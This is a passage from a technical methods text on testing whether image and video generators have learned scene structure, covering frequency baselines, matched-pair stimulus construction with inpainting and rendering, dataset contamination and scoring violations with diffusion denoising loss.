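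If the tester turns the picture upside down, the pot is still on the stove, but the floor is now at the top of the frame. With the invented counts, the frame baseline predicts that the effect of the misplaced pot will shrink from 2.6 to ln(420/150), about 1.0. If the effect stays at 2.6 instead, that is evidence against explaining it by position in the frame.

An effect that disappears when the scene is inverted is harder to interpret, because people also have trouble with inverted scenes. *Flipping the world upside down* describes how inversion preserves a scene's brightness, contrast and colour but disrupts people's use of context, and mentions an experiment in which it made people worse at finding a computer mouse in an office. The same weakness in a model therefore doesn't show that it lacks scene structure.

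Mirroring is a milder change, but less informative. It preserves every relation that matters here, and it hardly changes the frame baseline's predictions, because objects in photographs are spread about evenly between left and right. In Greene's photographs, the average centre of the objects was between 46% and 53% of the way across the image for every kind of scene. If mirroring changes a model's response a lot, the measurement is probably faulty.

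Photographing the room from another side avoids strange orientations. According to *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex*, people can predict objects across such changes of viewpoint. The experiment did not show whether people link objects to scenes through a hierarchy or in a single flat layer, and passing the same test would not show which of these a model uses.

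A test can separate how common an arrangement is from whether its objects are where they belong. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 kitchens have a pot on the floor and only 6 have a copper jam pan, always on the stove. A predictor based on how often each whole arrangement occurs would assign more surprise to the jam pan, by ln(5), or about 1.6. A model that represents where objects belong should respond more to the pot. People probably would too, since they tend to judge whether an arrangement makes sense, not how common it is. Greene gives the example of an earlier experiment that used a sand castle as an object that belongs on a beach, although few beaches have one.

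A baseline that considers only where each kind of object usually is would also pick out the pot, because 5% of pots are on the floor and every jam pan is on the stove. So the result can rule out raw frequency as an explanation, but not typical position.

### How much simple features can explain

Quite simple predictors can match people's responses to some extent, so checking whether a model does the same is no substitute for these tests. Kallmayer, Schnellen and Võ (2025) demonstrated this with *graph autoencoders* in *Predicting Perception of Scene Consistencies Using Graph Representations of Scene Grammar*. A graph here is a diagram of a scene in which each object is a point and lines connect the objects. The autoencoder is a small network trained to compress the graph into a short list of numbers and rebuild the graph from that list. To do this well, it has to learn regularities in its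 training graphs, without labels showing which scenes are odd.

Kallmayer and colleagues trained four versions of a model: a "what" version with the objects' identities, a "where" version with only their spatial relations, a version with both, and a control with only the number of objects. They then fed in the SCEGRAM scenes and used the compressed lists to predict the kind of room and people's ratings of each scene's consistency. Basic information about what and where improved the predictions over the control.

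The project page, *Predicting Human Perception of Scene Consistencies Using Graph Representations of Scene Grammar*, adds that the "what" version detected semantic violations. The version with both kinds of information captured the structural consistency of scenes but missed the semantic violations, and the version with only "where" information failed. The results only partly matched people's ratings.

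So a model can agree fairly well with human ratings using only object identities and rough spatial relations. If a large image generator predicts the SCEGRAM ratings about as well as these small networks do, that isn't evidence that it has learned anything richer. The combined version's loss of semantic sensitivity also shows that adding information to a single baseline doesn't always make it stronger, so it is safer to build the baselines separately and combine their predictions afterwards.

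Agreement with brain recordings has the same limitation. *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics* reports that a model built only from which objects appear together in photographs predicted activity in brain areas that respond to scenes, even when people saw single objects.

### Entering the baselines in a regression

With several baselines, the natural way to combine them is a regression. For each matched pair, let V be the model's response to the altered picture minus its response to the ordinary one. The tester then fits

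V = a + b₁F + b₂C + b₃P + b₄R + gS + error

F, C, P and R are the differences between the two pictures in object frequency, co-occurrence, position in the frame and position relative to the anchor. Each is scored so that a higher number means a less likely picture. S is 1 if the change breaks a rule of scene grammar and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient g is the average effect of breaking a rule after accounting for the baselines.

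To estimate g, the tester needs both violations and harmless changes with similar baseline scores. For example, a pot on a low open shelf is harmless but can be as near the bottom of the frame as a pot on the floor. Suppose that moving the pot to the shelf raises the model's response by 1.3 and moving it to the floor raises it by 2.0. Position in the frame can account for 1.3 in both cases, which leaves 0.7 for the violation. Without pictures like the one with the shelf, the tester would have to extrapolate from the regression to estimate the effect of a harmless move to the bottom of the frame.

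Adding the baselines one at a time, from weakest to strongest, helps narrow down what explains the model's response. If g drops to about zero when P is added, typical positions in the frame are enough to explain the response. If g remains above zero with P but drops to about zero when R is added, the model probably has information about particular pairs of objects, and the new-object test is the next one to run.

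A g near zero doesn't prove that a model has no structure. Well-placed objects are usually in common places, so S and the baselines rise and fall together, and the regression may be unable to separate their effects. Turini and Võ checked for this with variance inflation factors, which measure how well the other predictors can reproduce each one, and accepted values below 5. At a value of 5, the other predictors account for 80% of a predictor's variation. Choosing better pictures addresses the problem more effectively than improving the statistics. The kitchen with its stove on the floor is useful because it breaks the usual link between the right place and the common place.

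A g well above zero can also mislead, because a poor baseline fails to account for some learned associations. Wiesmann and Võ could predict scene recognition better from people's estimates of how frequent and specific objects are than from counts in labelled photographs. Photograph collections also differ a good deal. A classifier that Greene trained on simple layout statistics, such as the number and average size of objects, identified 61% of scenes in the main collection but only 17% in a second one. Counts from either collection might be a poor guide to what an image generator saw in training.

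The tester can check by improving the counts, for example with more photographs or with captions from the model's own training data, and fitting the regression again. If g shrinks with each improvement, the remainder is probably association that the baselines have not yet captured. If g stays about the same, and the model also treats the pot on the relocated stove as well placed, scene structure is the more likely explanation.

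## Making image pairs that differ only in the violation

A regression can account only for differences that the tester has measured. If editing software leaves a faint outline around the pot on the floor but not around the pot on the stove, a model may respond to the outline, and the tester will not detect this from counts of pots and stoves. Keeping such differences out of the pictures is safer than trying to correct for them afterward.

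Testers can make matched pairs by staging a scene and photographing it twice, cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another, rendering both scenes from a 3D model of a room, or having a generative model inpaint the object.

| Method | Control gained | Traces left in the picture | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged photographs | Object, place and camera, within the rooms available | Small changes of light between shots | Hours of work in each room |
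| Cut-and-paste | Any object in any existing photograph | Hard edges, wrong light or scale, missing shadows | Careful retouching by hand |
| 3D rendering | Every property, one at a time | An artificial look in every picture | Building the rooms and objects |
| Inpainting | Kind of object and rough location | Altered texture, often across the whole picture | Checking what the generator drew |

### Staged photographs

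An object photographed in a real scene, such as a flashlight in a bathroom, automatically has the right light, shadows and scale. *The Visual Integration of Semantic and Spatial Information of Objects* (Allegretti, D'Innocenzo and Coco, 2025) uses the flashlight example to introduce VISIONS, a set of 1,136 photographs. According to *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, the photographs come from 165 set-ups in seven kinds of place, including kitchens, offices and churches. Each set-up has four main versions, in which the object either belongs or doesn't and is on the left or the right. For 119 of the set-ups, four more versions swap the object with another one in the scene.

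To validate the set, 185 English speakers rated the objects alone, the scenes alone and the objects in their scenes. With separate ratings, a tester can check whether, for example, the flashlights are less familiar or more visually complex than the toothbrushes they replace. Allegretti and colleagues also recorded eye movements, and concluded that people pick up an object's meaning before looking at it directly and use that meaning to guide their early looks. Pasted edges are less likely to explain this result than the results of some older experiments.

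The left and right versions show whether a result depends on which half of the picture the object is in. They are not syntactic violations, since a toothbrush can be on either side of a bathroom. SCEGRAM is more useful for studying syntactic violations because it includes misplaced and floating objects. Both sets are small by machine learning standards because someone had to arrange every scene.

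### Cut-and-paste

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, used 2,259 pictures from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The pictures cover 55 kinds of object at four sizes. In one experiment, they cut out each object and pasted it at the same location in another photograph that either suited the object or didn't. People saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and typed what the object was.

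Pasting an object into another photograph can make it much harder to recognize, even when the new scene suits it. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *When Pigs Fly* that people correctly named 56.0% of the smallest objects in their original photographs, 18.8% in a different but suitable photograph and 5.9% in an unsuitable one. Moving the object to a suitable photograph accounts for 37 of the 50 percentage points lost between the original and unsuitable photographs. A tester who compared only those two conditions might attribute the whole drop to the violation.

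Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons, including unnatural edges, wrong relative sizes and the loss of clues specific to the original photograph. Losing those clues is not an editing fault, so the editing itself accounts for only part of the 37 points. For the largest objects, though, people apparently did better with almost no surroundings (77.4% accuracy) than with the object pasted into a suitable new photograph (70.7%).

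Models can react differently from people. A recognition network that Bomatter and colleagues built lost only 6 points when the smallest objects were moved to a suitable photograph, and another 33 when the photograph was unsuitable. A tester therefore can't use people's reactions to judge whether editing traces will affect a model.

The remedy is to paste the object into both pictures, so that any effect of the editing should be about the same in each. *Episodic memory and semantic knowledge interact to guide eye movements* describes 130 scenes for which the experimenters did this in Photoshop, for example by placing a frying pan in an expected part of a kitchen in one version and an unexpected part in the other.

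### 3D rendering

In a rendered room, software calculates the light and shadows, and the tester can move one object without moving anything else. Bomatter and colleagues used a simulated home environment with seven apartments to make 15,773 pictures of 36 kinds of object.

| Condition | What changes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 2,309 |
| No context | Grey or random noise replaces the surroundings | 2,309 |
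| Gravity | The object rises 25 centimetres and floats | 2,934 |
| Co-occurrence | The object is on an unlikely surface | 1,453 |
| Co-occurrence and gravity | The object floats in an unlikely place | 910 |
| Size | The object is two, three or four times as big | 5,858 |

They validated the conditions by asking 400 participants in each experiment to name the objects. Every kind of violation lowered accuracy, even enlarging an object, which normally makes it easier to recognise.

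The co-occurrence label can cover both semantic and syntactic violations. The condition includes a microwave in a bathroom, which is a semantic violation, and a mug on a chair, which is a syntactic one if mugs belong in that room. Anyone who wants to separate the two has to sort the pictures again.

The camera also follows the object to keep it in the centre of the picture. This rules out position in the frame as a cue, because a floating mug appears exactly where an ordinary mug would. But the background shifts when the mug rises, so the two pictures differ everywhere. A tester who wants to compare the denoising loss of whole images should keep the camera still.

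Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily tell their rendered images from photographs. A model trained mostly on photographs may assign a low probability to every rendered kitchen, and a misplaced pot may barely lower it further. The researchers addressed this concern by repeating their tests on two sets of real photographs, which is a good precaution when testing generative models too.

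Rendered scenes can also contain invented objects. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) replaced household items in the same simulated homes with invented shapes and assigned the shapes to places by arbitrary rules. A model has no prior knowledge of these objects, so it needs a chance to learn the rules before it can be tested on them.

### Inpainting

In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) made a much larger set of 97,722 pictures, called COinCO. They picked a random object in each COCO photograph, masked a box around it and had the image generator Stable Diffusion fill the box with an object from one of COCO's 80 categories, also picked at random. An object detector then checked whether the new object was there. If it wasn't, they tried up to twice more before discarding the picture.

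This check may affect which violations are kept. In a trial on 1,000 pictures, the detector missed about a third of the objects that people judged to be successfully inpainted. If it misses objects more often in scenes where they don't belong, as many recognition systems do, the check removes the strongest violations.

The inpainting model can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models, such as Flux and Qwen Image, tend to be worse at producing out-of-context objects and at staying within the specified region.

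Three vision-language models then judged whether each new object fitted its scene in location, size and relation to the other objects present. They agreed on 73,929 pictures, classing 64,879 as out of context and 9,050 as in context. People agreed with 95.1% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 of these pictures. That figure doesn't cover the other 24% of the set, which has no labels because the models disagreed. The models' reasons were less reliable than their verdicts. In 164 of the sampled pictures, the models agreed that the object was out of context but disagreed about why, and the most accurate model gave the right reason in 87.8% of these. Errors in the reasons matter to a tester who wants to separate semantic violations from syntactic ones.

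### How inpainting changes the rest of the picture

Most diffusion models used for inpainting work on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder compresses the whole picture beforehand and converts the result back into pixels afterward. This loses fine detail such as camera noise, so the area around the inpainted region changes slightly even if the diffusion model doesn't alter it.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured this effect with detectors of generated images. One detector flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only been through the autoencoder. It flagged 89% of inpainted pictures, but 11% after Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels outside the mask. They attribute about 97% of the change in the background to the autoencoder.

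When a tester compares an original photograph with an inpainted version, even things that weren't meant to change, such as the stove and the walls, differ between them. Restoring the original pixels outside the edited area removes these differences. Before the restoration, a simple classifier given only a summary of the fine and coarse detail in the background could separate untouched pictures from inpainted ones with an area under the curve of 0.94. Afterward, the area under the curve was exactly 0.5, the level of guessing. COinCO limits the problem similarly by inpainting a cropped area and blending it into the original photograph.

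The inpainted region itself still differs from a photograph. A detector that saw only this region was right about 75% of the time, with or without the restoration. Forgery detectors also located the new objects in COinCO, with areas under the curve from 0.85 to 0.97, although such scores are inflated when most of each picture is authentic. The ordinary picture in a pair therefore needs inpainting too. COOCo includes a control of this kind, in which a newly generated object replaces one of the same type. Models scored higher on this control than on the original photographs, possibly because editing traces made the objects stand out.

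To test a misplaced pot, the tester should edit both the stove and the floor in both pictures. In one picture, the tester inpaints a pot on the stove and a patch of bare floor. In the other, the tester inpaints a bare stove top and a pot on the floor. If the masks are the same and the original pixels are restored everywhere else, the presence of inpainted texture alone can't distinguish the pictures.

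Testing on unedited photographs afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Yang and colleagues trained small models on COinCO to judge whether objects fit, then tested them on 2,000 original photographs to check that they had not just learned inpainting artefacts. Accuracy at judging location rose from 47.6% before training to 91.4% after. But the correct answer was always that the object fitted, so a model that had become more likely to give that answer would also have scored higher. On a balanced set of inpainted pictures, accuracy rose only from 67.6% to 75.4%.

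### Crossing objects and scenes

The two pictures in a semantic violation pair contain different objects, so even with flawless editing they differ in more than the violation. The usual solution is a *crossed design*, which swaps objects between scenes, as SCEGRAM does. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* gives the example of a museum hall and a convenience store. Sculptures of a lion and a woman belong in the museum, and a cigarette packet and a bottle of alcohol belong in the store. All four objects appear in both places.

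A sculpted lion has a more complicated outline than a cigarette packet and a different texture, and it probably takes up more of the picture. If the tester used only the museum, any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of the violation. With both scenes, each object appears once as an ordinary object and once as a violation, so these differences cancel out, as does any difference in clutter between the museum and the store.

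The design can't cancel effects that depend on a particular combination of object and scene. For example, a pale sculpture might be hard to see against the museum's pale walls but obvious among the store's coloured packets. The violation also depends on the combination, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of visibility. Using many pairs helps, provided that violating objects aren't systematically more visible than ordinary ones. The lion must also be the same size in both pictures, or the effect of its area won't cancel.

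### Matching what crossing leaves over

The replacement object should be about as big in real life as the original. A sofa on a stove, for example, is wrong because of its size as well as its identity. COOCo uses people's ratings of real-world size to match the objects. The replacement should also cover a similar number of pixels, because replacing a larger area will usually change a model's total response more.

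Salience is harder to match because no single measure is right for every model. Bahn and colleagues used DeepGaze IIE, a neural network that predicts where people look, to check salience in 45 SCEGRAM pictures, and found no significant differences between ordinary scenes and either kind of violation. They also kept the region around the object the same size across the pictures they compared. For a generative model, a tester could add simpler measures, such as the contrast between the object and its immediate surroundings.

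Lighting and contact shadows are worth checking by eye. A pot on the floor darkens the floor around its base. Without this shadow it seems to hover, which turns a mild syntactic violation into an extreme one. An inpainting mask that fits the pot too tightly leaves no room for the new shadow and may leave behind the shadow of the object it replaced.

People's ratings are useful both before and after the pictures are made. Beforehand, a tester can choose combinations from *ObScene database* (Andrade, Cipriano and Raposo, 2023), which provides ratings of 898 object–scene pairs, such as a suitcase and an airport. A tester can also run a pretest, as in *Neural oscillations and top-down connectivity are modulated by object-scene congruency*, where 37 people first rated a larger pool of pairings. But the *ObScene* raters saw the object and the scene separately, so their ratings can't show whether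 the suitcase looks pasted on or is blocking a runway. People should therefore rate the finished pictures too.

The ratings also make graded violations possible. *Exploring the Semantic-Inconsistency Effect in Scenes* criticises the usual division into consistent and inconsistent objects, since some objects fit a scene more or less than others, and proposes a continuous measure based on language. COOCo also grades its objects by word similarity. This is convenient for large sets, but it makes the association account harder to test. Word similarity largely reflects which words people use together, so a model that has stored only such associations should reproduce the grades. It is better to grade the violations by human ratings and use word similarity as one of the baselines.

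### Pictures the model has seen before

A model may have trained on the test photographs, a problem known as *contamination*, whereas people in an experiment have almost certainly never seen them. COCO is a particular risk because so many other collections reuse it. COOCo takes its pictures from COCO, and one of the models it tests had trained on RefCOCO, a set of descriptions of objects in COCO photographs.

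Contamination distorts the comparison most when it affects only one picture in a pair. If a diffusion model has trained on the original kitchen photograph but not the edited one, it may predict the original better for that reason alone, which would look like a response to the violation. If the tester inpaints a new pot into both pictures, each combines the original background with a new object. The model could still have memorized that the original had a pot on the stove. In the picture without the violation, it therefore helps to place the new pot somewhere suitable where the original had none.

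Photographs of real oddities need no editing, but they don't come with matching photographs without the oddity. *Dataset Card for CAVE* describes a collection of real-world anomalies from Reddit, and Bomatter and colleagues used more than 1,000 web photographs of unusual relations, such as a dog riding a bike. A model may also have trained on these pictures, perhaps along with a comment that points out what is odd.

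Unpublished pictures are the safest. SCEGRAM has been public since 2016, and VISIONS and COinCO since 2025, so a recent model could have trained on any of them. A tester who relies on a public set should photograph or render a few dozen more pairs, keep them private and check that they give similar results.

### Pictures made by a related model

When Stable Diffusion inpaints a pot, it draws one that its training makes probable in that setting. A related model, with the same autoencoder or similar training data, can probably predict the result easily. If researchers inpaint only the violating picture, this predictability can hide the model's response to the violation. Inpainting both pictures reduces the bias but may not remove it, because the generator may draw a convincing pot on the stove and a distorted one on the floor.

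Researchers can make the same pairs with two unrelated generators, or render some of them with graphics software. If a model responds to the violations from only one source, it is more likely responding to quirks of that source's images than to scene structure.

Labels can introduce the same bias. COinCO's labels come from Molmo, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, with Qwen2.5-VL's explanations as the primary ones. If a Qwen model is tested against these labels, its score partly measures how closely its answers match those of its own model family.

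### Checklist for a published stimulus set

- Did the makers edit the ordinary pictures in the same way as the violating ones?
- If you cover the object, can a simple classifier still tell which pictures contain a violation?
- Does each object appear both where it belongs and where it doesn't?
- Do the object's size, contrast and position in the frame differ between conditions?
- Are semantic violations, misplaced objects and floating objects labelled separately?
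- Did people rate the finished pictures, including any that an automatic check found ambiguous?
- How many pictures did the makers discard, and did they discard more from one condition?
- Could the model have trained on these pictures, or on the photographs from which they were made?
- Did a related model draw or label any of them?

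## Scoring violations with the model's own likelihood

A tester can measure a diffusion model's response to a matched pair of pictures by comparing the denoising loss, the error in predicting added noise, between the two. The test requires no generated pictures or human judges.

### Computing the loss

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a noise level and draw a random pattern of noise.
2. Add the same noise to both pictures.
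3. Run the network on each noisy picture to get its prediction of the noise.
4. Square the difference between the predicted and the true noise at each point, and average over the picture.
5. Repeat with many noise levels and many random patterns, average the results for each picture, and subtract the ordinary picture's average from the violating picture's.

In symbols, the noisy version of a picture x is

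x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is the noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. If ε̂ is the network's prediction, the denoising loss is

L(x) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²

A misplaced pot can raise this number because predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean picture. Under heavy noise, a pot is only a dark smudge. If the smudge is on a stove, a pot is a good guess. If it is on the floor, the network may predict bare tiles and so count part of the pot as noise, which raises its error.

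Both pictures need the same noise because some random patterns are harder to predict than others, and that variation could hide the effect of a pot. Averaging over many patterns also helps, but it takes a lot of computation. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) used 100 noise levels and 20 patterns for image generators, or 2,000 predictions per picture. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) used ten noise levels for video generators.

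If the generator works on compressed pictures, the tester compresses both pictures before adding the noise. Many newer models predict a combination of the noise and the clean picture instead of the noise alone, and the tester uses the error in that prediction the same way. Because of such differences, raw losses from two models are not comparable, so Fukiage divides each model's loss differences by their standard deviation across all pairs in a task.

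To use this method, the tester must run the network on chosen inputs. Developers can do this with their own models and anyone can do it with open ones, but outsiders cannot do it with closed generators.

### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher likelihood

The denoising loss is related to likelihood through the *variational bound*, a quantity that is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the picture's probability under the model:

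−log p(x) ≤ B(x), where B(x) = Σ_t w_t · (average error at noise level t) + c

Here w_t is a weight for each noise level, and c collects terms that testers usually treat as constant. A low B(x) guarantees that the picture's probability is at least a certain size. The probability may be larger by an amount that B(x) does not determine, because the gap between the two sides can differ from picture to picture.

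Suppose the bound on −log p is 500 for the ordinary kitchen and 504 for the one with the pot on the floor. If the bound exceeds the true value by 20 for the first and 30 for the second, the true values are 480 and 474. The kitchen with the misplaced pot then has both the higher loss and the higher likelihood.

Yuan and colleagues write that one video is more probable than another if and only if its loss is lower, but this doesn't follow from the bound on the likelihood that they start from. The loss used in practice is even further from the likelihood, because testers usually weight all noise levels equally instead of using the weights in the bound. If the model compresses its images, the bound applies to the compressed version, not to the pixels.

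The comparison can still be useful. In a well-matched pair, the gaps are probably similar because almost everything in the two pictures is the same. But the tester has measured a difference in loss, and needs other evidence, such as agreement with human ratings, before treating it as a difference in how plausible the scenes are under the model.

### Removing differences between the objects

In a semantic violation pair, one object may be easier to predict than the other in any room, as in these invented losses:

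| | Kitchen | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Pot | 0.110 | 0.112 (violation) |
| Soap | 0.104 (violation) | 0.100 |

The model predicts soap more easily than the pot in both rooms. Soap's score is better by 0.006 in the kitchen, where it is the violation, and by twice as much in the bathroom, where it belongs. A tester who used only the kitchen would miss this difference and might conclude that the model has not learned what belongs there.

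With a crossed design, the tester can add up the two violating pictures and subtract the two ordinary ones:

(0.112 + 0.104) − (0.110 + 0.100) = 0.006

The result is the *violation cost*, the rise in loss that remains after removing differences between the objects themselves. It averages 0.003 per violating picture. The soap's loss is on average 0.009 lower than the pot's, which is why the violating picture had the lower loss in the kitchen comparison (−0.009 + 0.003 = −0.006).

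Counting how often the ordinary picture has the lower loss would have missed this, because a count leaves out the size of the difference. With these numbers, the model is wrong about the kitchen and right about the bathroom, so it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

A single violation cost could be positive by chance, so the tester computes one for each set of four pictures and checks whether the average is clearly above zero. For misplaced objects, the soap can serve as the control, like the cup in SCEGRAM's bathroom scene. A positive cost can still reflect co-occurrence or typical position, which the association baselines are meant to detect.

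### The bias towards simple pictures

Even an exact likelihood would be a poor measure of whether a scene makes sense. Plain pictures tend to get high likelihoods because they contain little that a model could predict wrongly. As Fukiage summarises, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that generative models often assign higher likelihoods to pictures unlike their training data than to the training data itself, and Serrà and colleagues (2020) linked this to the pictures' complexity.

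The bias also affects diffusion models. Fukiage used five that work directly on pixels to score a standard set of photographs with various kinds of damage. The loss rose as added noise made the pictures look worse to people, but pictures that looked worse because of blur, compression or reduced contrast tended to have lower losses. Across 25 image and video generators, a single picture's loss had almost no consistent relationship with how natural people thought it looked.

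Comparing the images within a pair doesn't remove the bias toward simpler images if the violation itself makes the picture simpler. Fukiage deleted one object's shadow in each of 96 rendered scenes. This made the scenes physically wrong, but the average loss fell in every model tested. When Fukiage instead swapped the shadows of two objects, which kept the amount of detail about the same, the more capable models gave the altered scenes higher losses.

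This is a particular problem for floating objects. A pot in mid-air leaves no dark patch where it would touch the stove, so the picture may be slightly simpler, and its lower loss could hide part of the increase caused by the violation. Moving a pot can also uncover a plain surface and hide a patterned one. Putting the soap in the same two places corrects for much of this if it covers about the same area. Another easy check is to save every picture with the same compression software and compare the file sizes, since complex pictures compress less. If the violating pictures have smaller files, their simplicity is hiding part of the violation's effect. If they have larger files, their complexity may be producing the apparent effect.

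### Evidence from faces and lighting

No published study appears to have scored SCEGRAM or VISIONS pairs with an image generator's denoising loss. The evidence for this method comes from faces, lighting and physics, so it shows that the loss can respond to some kinds of violation, but not that it responds to misplaced objects, such as a pot on the floor.

A direct test could use SCEGRAM, whose 62 scenes form 31 pairs that share objects. This would give 31 scores for semantic violations. At Fukiage's settings, scoring all 372 SCEGRAM photographs would take 744,000 noise predictions per model. That would be feasible, since Fukiage scored about three times as many pictures with each of 16 image generators.

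The face experiments use the Thatcher illusion. A face looks grotesque when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but the change is hard to notice when the whole photograph is inverted. Fukiage (2025), in *A comparison of image naturalness perception between humans and image generative models*, altered 140 faces in this way and had people rate the original and altered versions for naturalness on a five-point scale, both upright and inverted. The study also used the variational bound to estimate the likelihood of the same pictures under two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. It measured the unnaturalness of a change as the difference between the original and altered versions, using the ratings for people and the likelihood estimates for the models.

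Both models reproduced the illusion, giving upright faces significantly higher unnaturalness scores than inverted ones. Their scores also correlated moderately with human judgments of which faces looked worst, at 0.52 to 0.59 for upright faces and 0.29 to 0.49 for inverted ones.

The other experiment used 288 pairs of rendered scenes containing two or three objects. Fukiage made the lighting inconsistent by swapping the objects' positions or flipping an object. People and models both gave significantly positive unnaturalness scores on average, but people were more sensitive, and the models' scores only weakly predicted which pictures people found most unnatural (correlations of 0.22 to 0.26).

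The association account can explain much of the Thatcher illusion, although the illusion seems relevant to scene structure because the change keeps every feature in place and alters only its relation to the rest of the face. Photographs mostly show eyes the right way up, so upside-down eyes are rare in themselves. Inverting the whole altered face turns its eyes the right way up again. A model that had stored only how eyes usually look would therefore give the altered face a higher loss when it is upright than when it is inverted.

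In the 2026 study, the typical model's loss rose by 2.24 standard deviations for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones. The rise for inverted faces appears to contradict the association account, but it could come from the editing. Fukiage edited only one picture in each pair, and the blended edges around the flipped features could raise the loss a little in either orientation. Unusual eyes and blended edges together would produce a large rise for upright faces and a small one for inverted faces, as observed. A useful control would be to mirror the eyes and mouth from left to right in the comparison picture, which would leave similar edges but keep the features the right way up.

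The 2026 study repeated both tasks with 25 open generators, 16 for images and nine for video. The typical correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for lighting, and the best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. The large difference between upright and inverted faces inflates the face correlation. After Fukiage removed the average of each condition, the typical correlations were 0.41 for faces and 0.27 for lighting.

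Part of this agreement may reflect how much the picture changed. For comparison, Fukiage measured how far apart the two pictures in each pair were inside ordinary image-recognition networks. This distance measures the size of a change but not whether it made the picture worse. For the five best recognition networks, the typical correlation with people's ratings was 0.66 for faces and 0.49 for lighting, compared with 0.82 for faces and 0.60 for lighting for the five best generators. The generators' losses still predicted the ratings after Fukiage accounted for these distances.

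The lighting pictures are a better example for scene experiments because the editing was cleaner. To swap two shadows, Fukiage mirrored the floor and left the objects unchanged. The objects hovered slightly above the floor so that the edit didn't cut through a point of contact.

People easily noticed the wrong shadow when it belonged to a teapot, which has an obvious front and back, but hardly noticed it when it belonged to a knotted ring. The best generators' losses followed the same pattern. But people rated even a slightly wrong reflection colour as very unnatural, while the generators' losses rose only a little for a small error and steeply for a large one. The participants knew which feature to judge, so their ratings may exaggerate how much such errors bother people in ordinary viewing.

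Larger generators generally responded more strongly to violations, but their responses weren't always closer to people's. For reflections, the response grew with model size but agreement with people did not. A strong response therefore doesn't imply that a model's expectations resemble people's, and the tester should also compare the model's responses with people's ratings picture by picture.

### Evidence from impossible videos

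Yuan and colleagues applied the method to video generators. They rendered 12 kinds of event, including a swinging pendulum, a waving cloth, a falling droplet and a moving shadow. Each event has ten variations, which differ in properties such as shape, texture and setting. Within a variation, some videos obey the laws of physics and others break one, for example when a ball passes through another or a shadow vanishes.

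Their measure, the Plausibility Preference Error, is the proportion of comparisons in which the possible video fails to get the lower loss:

PPE = (1/R) Σ_r [1/(M_r N_r)] Σ_j Σ_k 1[L(possible video j) ≥ L(impossible video k)]

R is the number of variations, and M_r and N_r are the numbers of possible and impossible videos in variation r. The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Random choices would give an error of 50%.

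Averaged over the 12 events, the errors of the 12 generators ranged from 43.6% to 60.8%. Even the best was not far from chance. For single events, the range was much wider, from 13.3% to 84.4%, as these five models illustrate:

| Generator | Average error | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 43.6% | 21.7% (pendulum) | 77.1% (waving cloth) |
| Wan2.1-T2V-14B | 43.8% | 13.3% (pendulum) | 64.0% (river) |
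| CogVideoX-2B | 48.2% | 18.3% (orbiting shadow) | 83.3% (cube hitting a pile of balls) |
| Mochi | 51.9% | 28.6% (draped cloth) | 84.4% (cube hitting a pile of balls) |
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% | 44.0% (river) | 78.6% (waving cloth) |

A model with no information about physics should make errors about half the time, unless the possible and impossible videos also differ in some other way. An error rate of 84% means that the impossible videos usually had lower losses, which ignorance of physics alone cannot explain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the videos also differ in simplicity, since an impossible event can be easier to predict than a real one. In one of their impossible videos, for example, parts of a cloth freeze, and still cloth is easier to predict than fluttering cloth.

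The same reasoning makes the low errors harder to interpret. A 13% error can reflect the complexity of the impossible videos if an 84% error can reflect their simplicity. Some of the impossible videos have their frames in a scrambled order, which creates sudden jumps. A model could give these videos high losses just because it has learned that consecutive frames are usually similar, without having learned anything about pendulums. An average near 50% is ambiguous too. It could mean that a model has no preference, but Mochi's average comes from large errors in both directions.

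Yuan and colleagues controlled for appearance by keeping the camera, lighting, textures and object shapes the same within a variation. They also checked whether models with low errors simply make better-looking videos. Performance on the physics test had a correlation of −0.05 with aesthetic quality, −0.01 with both subject consistency and background consistency, and 0.15 with smooth motion. These results suggest that the test doesn't rank models by visual quality, although 12 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The correlations don't address the simplicity bias, which concerns differences between the two videos in a pair.

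Each model also generated 120 videos of the same kinds of event, and people rated how well the videos obeyed physics. The ranking of models by these ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.44 with the ranking by loss. If there are no ties, this means that the two rankings put about 72% of the pairs of models in the same order. Three automatic judges of the videos matched the human ranking somewhat less well, with values from −0.09 to 0.39. For single events, the agreement between the loss and human rankings ranged from −0.09 for the droplet to 0.56 for the cube hitting the balls. The loss is therefore a fair guide to which of two models makes more plausible videos overall, but a poor one for some events.

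#### Follow-up studies

Playing a real video backwards prevents differences in appearance, since the reversed video has exactly the same frames. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,232 videos and 13 generators. The models gave the forward version the lower loss in 41% to 59% of cases, while people identified the right direction 79% of the time. Again, some models were consistently wrong. HunyuanVideo was right for 86.5% of the videos of human actions, but for 25.8% of a set of general everyday clips.

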